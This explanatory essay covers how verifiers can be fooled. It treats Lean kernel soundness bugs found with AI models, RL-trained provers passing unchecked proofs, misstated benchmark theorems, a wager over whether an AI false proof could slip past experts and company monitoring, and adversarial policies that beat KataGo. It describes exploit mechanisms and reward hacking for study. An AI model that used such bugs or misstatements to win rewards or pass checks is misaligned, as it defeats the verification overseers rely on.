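A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is a program in which people write proofs that a computer can check. A Lean user writes source text containing a statement and its proof, which is often a list of commands such as "simplify" or "use induction". A component called the elaborator carries out the commands, fills in everything the user left implicit, and produces a proof term, which spells out every step in a small formal language. Another component, the kernel, then checks the proof term against the statement.

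Bugs in the elaborator don't endanger the result, because the kernel rejects any faulty proof terms they produce. But Lean users can extend the elaborator with their own code (metaprogramming), which runs with few restrictions. This code can change what the word "theorem" does, write files to disk, or interfere with the process the kernel runs in. A hostile file can therefore make Lean appear to have checked a proof when it has not.

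A separate tool called comparator protects against this. It takes a trusted file containing the statement and an untrusted file containing the claimed proof. It processes the untrusted file in a sandbox, exports the proof as plain data that cannot run code, and confirms that the exported proof establishes the trusted statement using only a short list of permitted axioms. Comparator cannot make up for an error in the kernel's rules, so careful users also run nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

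Logicians write "False" for a statement that has no proof and from which every other statement follows. For example, a proof that 0 = 1 becomes a proof that 0 = 7 when both sides are multiplied by 7, and similar steps lead to any other claim. So a kernel that accepts one proof of False can be made to accept any statement. A model that found such a proof would earn the reward on every problem, whereas a gap in the tests for one programming exercise seldom helps with the next.

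### The search for proofs of False

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, to search for such proofs. He found seven in Rocq, none in Lean's official kernel, and some in unofficial Lean checkers. On 22 July Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Exploiting it required running a hostile metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect people who used comparator.

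Three days later Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Extensive testing has found no exception. Kumar's proof contained none of the placeholders that Lean users put where a step is missing, and both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

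The proof exploited a bug in the kernel's handling of inductive types, which are data types that a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. A tree, for instance, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. Because this definition puts trees inside another type, the list, the kernel builds an auxiliary type to check it. If the outer type had a parameter that its contents never used, that parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. Lean's elaborator would have caught the mistake, but a metaprogram can send a definition straight to the kernel.

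According to the Lean developers' account, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, nanoda did check the parameter that Lean neglected, but it had an unrelated bug in how it extracted a component from a structure. The proof filled the place Lean failed to check with an expression that the old nanoda would accept. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs surfaced at the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available.

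On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers posted a fix within an hour and released Lean 4.32.2 the same day, warning that the bug worked even against comparator. Kumar had meant the disproof as a demonstration, and people who read it could see that it was not a valid proof. His company uses Candle, a proof checker he co-wrote whose correctness is formally proved.

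The developers then reviewed more of the kernel. Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, contained a dozen kernel changes, five of which fixed soundness bugs, including the two from July. On 21 August, Lean 4.33.1 closed three more ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. Lean 4.34.0 followed on 14 September with the same fixes and further defensive checks.

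One of Selsam's bugs was in how Lean's kernel stops users from extracting data from a proof. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so if users could extract data, someone could wrap 0 in one proof and 1 in another and derive that 0 equals 1. The kernel enforces this restriction only for propositions, and when it could not determine whether something was a proposition, it treated it as not being one. nanoda had the same flaw.

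Another bug arose from the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition, which sometimes rejects true equalities. The test might accept that A equals B and that B equals C, but reject that A equals C. To save time, the kernel stored its successful comparisons in groups, so after accepting the first two equalities it would also accept the third. Whether it accepted that A equals C therefore depended on what it had compared before. A crafted input used this to make the kernel build an induction rule whose two halves did not match, and derived False from it. An OpenAI agent found two ways to do this, and nanoda rejects both.

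The last of the three bugs was in the software beneath the kernel. Lean counts the references to each object so that it can reuse the object's memory once nothing refers to it. The count has 32 bits, so it wraps around after about 4.3 billion values. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an input could overflow the count, make Lean reuse memory that was still needed, and use the resulting corruption to prove False.

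| Fixed | Kind of flaw | What the separate tools did |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A hostile program in the kernel's own process could pass off an invalid definition | Comparator protects against it |
| 28 July | The kernel left part of a nested data type unchecked | Comparator did not help; nanoda rejects the proof, except for versions with its own separate bug |
| 10 August | The kernel did not recognise that a type might turn out to be a proposition | Comparator alone did not help |
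| 21 August | The answer to a comparison depended on earlier comparisons | nanoda rejects both known exploits |
| 21 August | The kernel skipped a rule when it could not classify a term | nanoda accepted the proof too; lean4lean, another checker, probably rejects it |
| 21 August | A memory counter overflowed | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime software were unaffected |

The developers fixed eight soundness bugs in a month, including two that are not in the table and did not affect comparator users. Stérin's search had found none of the eight. Lean changes often, so some may have been newer than his search, but the result is also consistent with stronger models searching the same code more thoroughly. Either way, a clean search in March did not reliably indicate what a search would find in July.

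The developers note that ordinary proof work would not trigger Selsam's bugs, because each needs a deliberately constructed input. The bugs matter when a proof comes from an untrusted source, such as a model being trained against the kernel.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, complains in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic, that Lean's kernel does too much. He acknowledges that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. Isabelle's kernel contains only a few basic rules of logic. When a user defines a type of trees, code outside the kernel constructs it from simpler objects and proves its induction rule as a theorem, so a mistake in that code makes the proof fail. Lean's kernel accepts inductive types directly and generates their induction rules itself.

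The bugs of 2026 partly support Paulson. Both the Collatz proof and the exploits of the comparison bug used inductive types. Breitner has since written a tool, lean-inductive-models, that translates such types into simpler ones, which is a step towards Isabelle's approach. The tool also catches both exploits of the comparison bug. But a smaller kernel would not have prevented the memory bug.

### Proofs that passed without a kernel check

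Stérin, Kumar and Selsam were looking for bugs, but an optimizer can also run into them while trying to prove theorems. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found at least three such cases among proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a set of mostly olympiad-style problems, and two were for problems from the Putnam, a North American university competition.

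Each Putnam proof used a command that searches Lean's library for a suitable theorem. In the version of Lean used for the evaluation, this command could leave a placeholder for the missing step without reporting an error. Lean normally warns about placeholders, but an unrelated error, which Lean did not report, stopped the elaborator before it sent the theorem to the kernel, so the warning never appeared. The evaluation therefore counted the problem as solved.

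The kernel made no mistake here, because it never received the theorem. The false acceptance came from treating the absence of an error message as proof. Lean 4.20.0 fixed the bug, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that evaluators also use Lean to check which axioms each finished theorem depends on. They warn that provers trained with reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim, especially since a stuck model has an ordinary reason to search the library. Nobody has shown that training made the habit more common, though the model could benefit from a bug without looking for one.

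A proof can also pass by enlarging the trusted base. Lean allows a proof to rely on the output of a compiled program instead of the kernel's slower calculation. Researchers at the security firm Trail of Bits, while using GPT-5.6 to review code, found a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its mathematical definition. Their *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses this disagreement to "prove" the theorem in a few lines, while the formal proof by Anthropic's Claude takes 13 million lines. Lean marked the short version as checked. But Lean also lists any reliance on compiled code as an extra axiom, which readers can see by asking for the proof's axioms and which comparator does not allow.

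### Misstated theorems

The audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues dealt mainly with the statements that provers are asked to prove. It covered about 10,000 problems from five benchmarks in 13 versions. Automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of them a machine could certify a defect, such as a counterexample, assumptions that nothing can satisfy, or an unsound axiom. Half of the certified defects were axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Several versions are copies of one another, so these figures don't give an error rate.

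Some defects come from Lean's conventions. Subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a statement copied from a textbook can change its meaning without producing an error. Other defects come from careless translation. One problem concerned 997 points in a plane and asked for a proof that they have at least 1,991 different midpoints. The first formal version didn't require the points to be different. If all 997 coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the statement was false and no prover could solve it.

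Another problem described an infinite repeating word made from two letters and gave its minimal period, the shortest distance after which it repeats. The formal version required that the word not repeat after any smaller distance, but did not exclude zero. Every word repeats after a distance of zero, so no word met the condition. The theorem was therefore vacuously true, and a prover could solve it without any combinatorics.

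Some of these mistakes lower provers' scores and others raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which had solved none of the originals, solved three of the corrected ones, and another prover solved two. In ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, some statements were weaker than intended, and repairing them lowered the pass rates of the provers tested.

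Misstatements do the most harm when a prover's success is surprising. Suppose 2% of the statements in a hard benchmark are trivial by accident, and a prover solves all of these but only 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 statements it solves 200 trivial ones and 98 real ones, so about two-thirds of its successes are worthless, even though the kernel checked every proof correctly. Misstatements also occur outside benchmarks. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem in a database of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the formal version was weaker than the question Erdős intended, which nobody had noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

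Language models can help find such errors, but not reliably. On 92 problems with known defects, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct, so a person still has to read every statement it flags.

Even a sound kernel does not check whether a statement is the intended one, whether the original problem was sensible, or whether the evaluation counted the right thing.

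### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and concedes that some results without a Lean proof may be wrong.

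OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. The share with problems is at least that high, since the count includes only what people caught early on.

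Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. In late November, Infobae still counted three withdrawals. The other human assessments it reports concern individual papers and their readability. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

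Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. The company released only the results it considered significant. A list of failures would help outsiders estimate how often the model finds a correct proof, which affects the odds that an unchecked manuscript is right.

A Lean proof may leave the written proof published with it unchecked. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds that they differ. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs m + 5, and it reaches its bound by a different calculation.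 The Lean proof also has a different bound for the effect of pressure and a different argument for it.

In a small example, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and they asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean confirmed the theorem, which was true, but the argument they had asked the model to formalize was still wrong.

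They do not claim that the Navier–Stokes paper contains an error. Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch matters more to a mathematician who wants to build on the paper than to someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, because anyone who cites the lemma with m + 4 derivatives relies on a statement that Lean has not checked.

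An announcement can also claim more than the formal theorem proves. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. Proving this is part of another of the seven Millennium Prize problems. A committee of physicists released the Lean code in November. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit calls the announcement misleading because the code proves a weak form of existence that, according to the official problem description, does not count on its own. A kernel cannot resolve his complaint, because it is about which theorem the code proves.

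A proof can establish more than its makers claimed. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, relaying a *New Scientist* report of 4 December, describes an OpenAI result about the limits of Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. Outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that the proof solves a harder problem than the one the model was given.

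### A wager on false proofs

In September 2026 two specialists in formal methods, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether an AI-generated false proof would fool experts within a year. To win, Max needs a Lean proof that passes comparator and draws discussion on Lean's chat forum, for example because it claims a significant result. At least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time on it, and the flaw must go unnoticed for at least 48 hours. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle misstatement.

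Max argues that Lean is attractive for training models because it checks proofs automatically, that companies have strong commercial reasons to use it, and that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. He notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found their bugs in a deliberate search or while cheating in training. He thinks a model that has learned to get past both the kernel and a company's monitoring could probably fool people too. His background in computer security also makes him wary of any guarantee, since attackers have, for example, changed data in a computer's memory by exploiting the physics of the chip.

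Thomas, who reviews metaprograms for Lean's mathematical library, also expects more bugs and more cheating. He bets against Max because he thinks a false proof leaves too many traces. Comparator exports every proof as inert data, which investigators can examine in a fresh copy of Lean with any tools they like. For example, anyone who wrote the faulty definition in Kumar's disproof back out as ordinary source text would get an error before the definition reached the kernel. Code that interferes with Lean also has to use distinctive functions, which a text search can often find. He worries most about very long proofs, because a model can write a hundred million lines and a trick is much harder to find in a proof of that size. He concedes that he has thought less about misstatements.

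The Collatz episode is weak evidence for Thomas, because Kumar was not trying to hide his trick. The Navier–Stokes mismatch would not count for Max, since the Lean theorem itself is not in dispute, but it took four weeks for anyone to publish the mismatch. Misstatements may give Max a better chance than kernel bugs do, because a second kernel cannot detect them and Thomas says they are the part of the problem he has analysed least.

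### What would settle the matter

Failed searches for bugs can't show that a kernel is sound, but a proof about the kernel's code could. Mario Carneiro and others are working on one for lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean. Nested inductive types, which the Collatz proof exploited, are among the last parts still to be formalized. The proof will need some assumption beyond Lean's axioms, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. The proof also won't cover the hardware the kernel runs on.

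Whether training leads models to exploit kernels is a separate question, and easier to answer. Researchers could train a prover against a version of Lean from before the July repairs, without mentioning the bugs, and run every accepted proof through the repaired kernel. Any proof the repaired kernel rejects would be a candidate exploit. Finding none in a long run with a strong model would be good evidence that these bugs are hard to reach by accident. Companies that train on Lean could also recheck the proofs they have already rewarded with current versions of several kernels and publish the disagreements. That might show how OpenAI's models came across their bugs.

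The most useful measure of misstatements is their rate among theorems that provers have solved, which may be much higher than the rate among all theorems. To estimate it, mathematicians who haven't seen the original questions could explain in plain language what each formal statement means in a random sample of solved theorems. Other mathematicians could then compare those explanations with the claims people made for the results.

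## Go programs: exact rules and learned evaluations

Checking a finished game of Go is much easier than checking a proof. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of connected stones, and removes it from the board, by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, one after the other. A short program can then count each side's stones and the empty points that only that side surrounds, add a few points for White because Black moved first, and name the winner.

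Counting the score halfway through a game does little to show who will win. A program could in principle play every continuation to the end, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Strong programs therefore use a value network, a neural network that estimates the winner from an unfinished position. They rely on the rules as an exact verifier of finished games and on the value network as a fallible verifier of any position.

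### How exact results train an estimate

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. KataGo, a strong open-source program, trains in much the same way. Its network has a policy output, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value output. Training repeats four steps:

1. Before each move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time and evaluating each with the network.
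2. It plays a move, usually the one whose branch of the tree grew largest.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the policy towards the moves that the search preferred, and the value towards the actual result.

The search decides where to extend the tree by following, at each of its own turns, the move c with the highest

V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

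V(c) is the average value of the positions examined after c, and p(c) is the policy's probability for c. N is the number of positions in the tree from the current one onwards, n(c) is the number after c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours likely moves that the search has explored little. If α is 1 and N is 101, the second term is 1 for an unexplored move with a probability of 10%, and 0.06 for a move with a probability of 50% and 80 positions after it.

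When the search reaches the end of a game, the program uses the exact result. For every other position, it uses the network's estimate. AlphaGo Zero also used this estimate to resign games against itself that looked lost, which saved computing time. Its designers made it play one game in ten to the end anyway, to check that it won fewer than 5% of the games it would otherwise have resigned.

AlphaGo Zero's training minimises (z − v)², where v is the network's value for a position and z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. The best possible v is the average result, so v should be 0.6 for positions that the player to move wins 80% of the time. The results are exact, but they show who won when the program played itself, not who would have won with perfect play. If neither side ever notices a certain way to capture a group, such groups survive in every game, and the network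 learns from correct results that they are safe.

### Moves 37 and 78

AlphaGo, the program that played Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players. Its 37th move in the second game was a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than players usually approached an opponent's stone there. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, cite the AlphaGo team's estimate that a human had a one in 10,000 chance of playing it. That figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good. AlphaGo chose the move because its search rated the consequences highly.

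AlphaGo's win is weak evidence that the move was good, because the result depends on all of a player's moves. AlphaGo won four of the five games in the match, so it might well have won this one with an ordinary move. Lee also resigned, so nobody counted the board. Better evidence came later from professionals, whose judgment had played no part in AlphaGo's search. They studied the move, came to regard it as strong, and played similar ones themselves.

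In the fourth game the surprising move was Lee's 78th, a stone wedged between AlphaGo's stones in the centre. AlphaGo answered it badly and later resigned. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and that the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. Many professionals have since concluded that a correct reply would have defeated Lee's move. If so, the move worked because AlphaGo misjudged it, but Lee's win is still valid.

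### A win that depended on the scoring

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, deliberately searched for misjudgments of this kind. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary could not see KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position, and its search used that network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves so that it would not just imitate its opponent.

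An adversary that started as a random network would lose every game against the full KataGo and learn little, so the team first trained it against early versions of KataGo. They switched to a stronger version each time the adversary was winning more than half of its games. The rules of Go decided every game, so the adversary could not gain from a position that only looked good.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against the strongest available version of KataGo, which played without search. In that mode KataGo is about as strong as a weak professional. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing time used to train KataGo. The adversary won by securing one corner and scattering a few stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was much stronger. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too.

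KataGo would have won easily under human scoring. Players agree at the end of a game on which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them, and remove them before counting. Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp–Taylor rules, which are common in computer Go. In this version, a program does the scoring and removes an opponent's stray stones only from areas that a player could not lose even by passing every turn. Elsewhere, stray stones stay on the board, and an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither side. KataGo therefore scored almost nothing for its large area beyond its stones, while the adversary's corner counted in full.

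Some people suspected that KataGo passed because it was following human conventions. Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off all its features for human-style play, and that KataGo had trained under these rules and received them as an input. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its value network put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, although it was one move away from losing by about 86.

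KataGo could have captured the stray stones before passing without losing any points. Kharma and Schintke (2026) point out in *Solving Go under Positional Superko* that playing inside one's own territory loses nothing when the score counts both stones and territory. With perfect play, then, this difference between human and computer scoring doesn't change the result, and it only hurts a player who passes too early.

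Other differences between rule sets matter even with perfect play. Every rule set needs a rule against repetition, because players could otherwise capture and recapture forever. One simplified set bans the immediate recapture and has special conventions for longer cycles, while positional superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Kharma and Schintke solved a board of 4 by 7 points exactly under positional superko and found that Black wins by 12 points. Under the simplified rules Black wins by 28, the entire board. Whether Black can take the whole board therefore depends on the repetition rule, much as the truth of a theorem about subtraction can depend on how Lean defines subtraction.

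### The ring

To stop the first attack, Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside territory it could not lose. The first adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. But the rule also kept KataGo from passing in standoffs where whoever moves first loses stones. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs and beat the modified program.

The team then trained a new adversary against the modified KataGo, this time also increasing KataGo's search during training. This adversary was trained with 14% as much computation as KataGo and found a different weakness. It places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. The value network typically gives KataGo a winning chance above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses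 only one move before the capture.

The table shows the results against the original KataGo, without the restriction on passing. The adversary always examined 600 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human when it examines about 128 or more positions per move.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
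| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million positions, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but is otherwise a poor player. A Go novice on the team beat it, and it had a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server.

Humans can also use the strategy. Another team member, a Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, even when they examined 100,000 positions per move. Other players have since repeated the attack against several programs.

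Whether these wins are discoveries depends on what they are claimed to show. A game record shows that a legal sequence of moves beats KataGo, and anyone can check it by replaying the game and counting the score under the rules. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness, so the result is a discovery about KataGo. It is also an exploit of the value network, because the adversary steered into positions that the network wrongly evaluated as won. The wins are almost no evidence that the adversary plays good Go. It plays like a beginner, although its record against KataGo alone would suggest that it is the strongest player in the world.

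KataGo's estimates were accurate enough on the positions that arise in ordinary games to make it superhuman, but the adversary could beat it by steering nearly every game into one kind of position that it misjudged. Optimizers can exploit errors in learned rewards for language models in the same way.

### Attempts to repair the value network

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary had won none of 50 games against the newest version, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program. The retrained adversary won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing a ring.

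Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair after more training and tried two others. They ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against the improved KataGo. They also replaced the convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings.

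| Defended program | Attack | Attacker's training computation, as a share of the defender's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 13% | 65% at 4,096 positions per move; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the series | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
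| After nine rounds | Ring, new adversary | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer | Ring | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but positional superko forbids it because the move would recreate an earlier position, and a dead adversary group comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. The program therefore had the exact rules, but its estimate did not properly account for their consequences.

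After the arms race, the program, with some search, beat every adversary it had trained against in nearly every game. But the last adversary still won 42% of games against the program when it examined 65,536 positions per move. To a human, this adversary's attack looked only slightly different from the earlier ones, mainly in the size and position of the group inside the ring. The training also weakened the program's ordinary play, and the KataGo version it started from won 66% of games against it. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defences, which limited the number of rounds.

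The transformer failed too, so convolution is probably not the main cause. This comparison is harder to interpret than the others because Tseng and colleagues had trained their transformer for a much shorter time than KataGo. The transformer had to examine 32,768 positions per move to play at the level of the best humans, and its adversary used more total computation than it did. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer examined 512 positions per move. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines convolution with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues regard it as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

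They suspect self-play instead. A program that meets only copies of itself may never face a ring attack and so never learn that it works. Seeding 0.08% of games with such positions was enough to stop a known attack, which supports this explanation. But self-play doesn't explain why the training transferred so badly to rings of a different size. Tseng and colleagues suggest training with a larger and more varied set of attacks, or against a population of different players. No later study seems to have reported a Go program that withstands newly trained adversaries.

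### Whether deeper search is enough

A defender of these programs could reply that the value network was always meant to be used with search. Search plays out moves until the capture appears on the board, and with unlimited search the program would evaluate every position exactly. On this view, the attacks only show that KataGo needs to search more.

Wang and colleagues found some support for this. They took ten games that KataGo had lost while examining 1,600 positions per move, and went back to the last point where it could still have won. KataGo preferred a winning move in five of the ten games when it examined 50,000 positions, and in eight when it examined 500,000. Some of the attacks in Tseng and colleagues' study also fail against moderate search. The new adversary won 81% of games against the arms-race program when that program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it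 examined 4,096.

However, the ten positions came from an early adversary that had trained against a KataGo that searched little. The final adversary, which had trained against KataGo at up to 131,072 positions per move, set longer traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at 10 million positions, it captured the ring on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 games against a KataGo that searched less. Each extra move multiplies the number of continuations that the search may have to examine. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million positions per move, it chose a losing move even after examining a billion positions. These were hard cases, since KataGo had already lost the games despite a deep search, but a billion positions is about a hundred times more than programs use even in tournaments against each other.

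Humans don't need such deep search. Tseng and colleagues note that amateurs can defend against every ring attack in their study almost without fail, by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is in danger. The network lacks a simple feature that people learn easily. More search can partly make up for this, but only where the capture comes soon enough to be found.

Exact search is possible for small problems. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) used programs that prove whether a group of stones can survive. One problem involved a rare pattern in which a player lets several stones be captured and then captures in return. In some positions, the neural network guiding the search rated the losing side as winning, and in one it gave White a value of 0.99. The study suggests that the training data contained too few examples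 of the pattern. Bad estimates slow this kind of solver down, but they do not count as proof.

Kharma and Schintke's solver divides the work the same way for whole boards. A small learned model estimates who will win from each position, and the solver uses the estimates only to decide what to examine next. This cut the number of search steps by a factor of 2.8. The solver takes 16 minutes to solve a 5 by 5 board and has solved boards of up to 30 points, compared with 361 points on a full board.

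## Equivalence solvers and numerical scoring programs

Like Kharma and Schintke's Go solver, equivalence solvers and numerical scoring programs can be exact within a fixed limit. An equivalence solver, for example, may cover every pair of 64-bit numbers but no larger ones. A numerical scoring program computes how good a proposed object is, such as how tightly an arrangement packs circles into a square. An optimizer can gain from anything outside the limit.

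### Searching for an input that makes two programs differ

Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor, often replace one instruction with a faster one. To double a number, a processor can add the number to itself or shift its binary digits one place to the left. On 8-bit numbers, both operations drop any digit that no longer fits, so doubling 200 gives 144 (400 minus 256).

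To prove that the two methods always agree, an engineer writes a formula that is true only if x has eight binary digits and x + x differs from the shifted x in at least one digit. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver then searches for an x that makes the formula true. It can treat the eight digits as unknowns and work out the addition column by column. In binary, adding a digit to itself leaves 0 and carries that digit into the next column (0 + 0 = 0 and 1 + 1 = 10). Each digit of the sum is therefore the digit of x one place to the right, just as it is after shifting. No x satisfies the formula, so the two methods agree on all 256 inputs.

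Checking all 256 input combinations would also have worked. Two 64-bit inputs have about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, which is too many to check, but the argument about columns is hardly longer for them.

Suppose a compiler working with unsigned 8-bit integers replaces "double x, then halve the result" with plain x. This is correct for every number from 0 to 127, but at 128 the doubled value overflows to 0, so the original program returns 0 instead of 128. A programmer who tests only small numbers will miss the error, while a solver will return 128 or another number that exposes it. Anyone can confirm that answer by running both programs. If no such number exists, some solvers can write out a proof of this for a small separate program to check.

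### Tests for the search, proofs for the result

A superoptimizer searches for the shortest or fastest program that does the same job as a given one. Massalin (1987), in *Superoptimizer*, tried every sequence of instructions for a Motorola processor in order of length. Fully comparing the logic of each candidate with that of the original was too slow, so Massalin ran the candidates on a few chosen inputs. This eliminated nearly all the wrong ones, and Massalin inspected the remaining candidates by hand.

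The best-known result computes the sign of a number (−1, 0 or 1) in four instructions without jumps. The processor has a one-bit flag that records whether the last operation overflowed or borrowed.

1. Double the number, which pushes its sign digit into the flag.
2. Subtract a second register from itself and subtract the flag as well. This leaves −1 for a negative number and 0 otherwise.
3. Subtract the doubled number and the flag from 0. This needs a borrow, and so sets the flag, unless the original number was 0.
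4. Double the second register and add the flag.

A negative number gives −2 + 1 = −1, a positive one gives 0 + 1 = 1, and zero gives 0. A reader can check these three cases in a minute, so human reading was a good enough final check for programs this short.

*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2013) automated the final check and dropped the exhaustive search. Its system, STOKE, makes random changes to a program and scores the result on estimated speed and on how many digits of its output are wrong on a set of test inputs. STOKE sometimes keeps a change that worsens the score, so it can pass through incorrect programs on the way to a good one. A candidate that passes every test may still be wrong, so a validator then builds the formula and uses a solver to look for an input on which the candidate and the original differ. STOKE adds any such input to the tests, and the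 search can continue.

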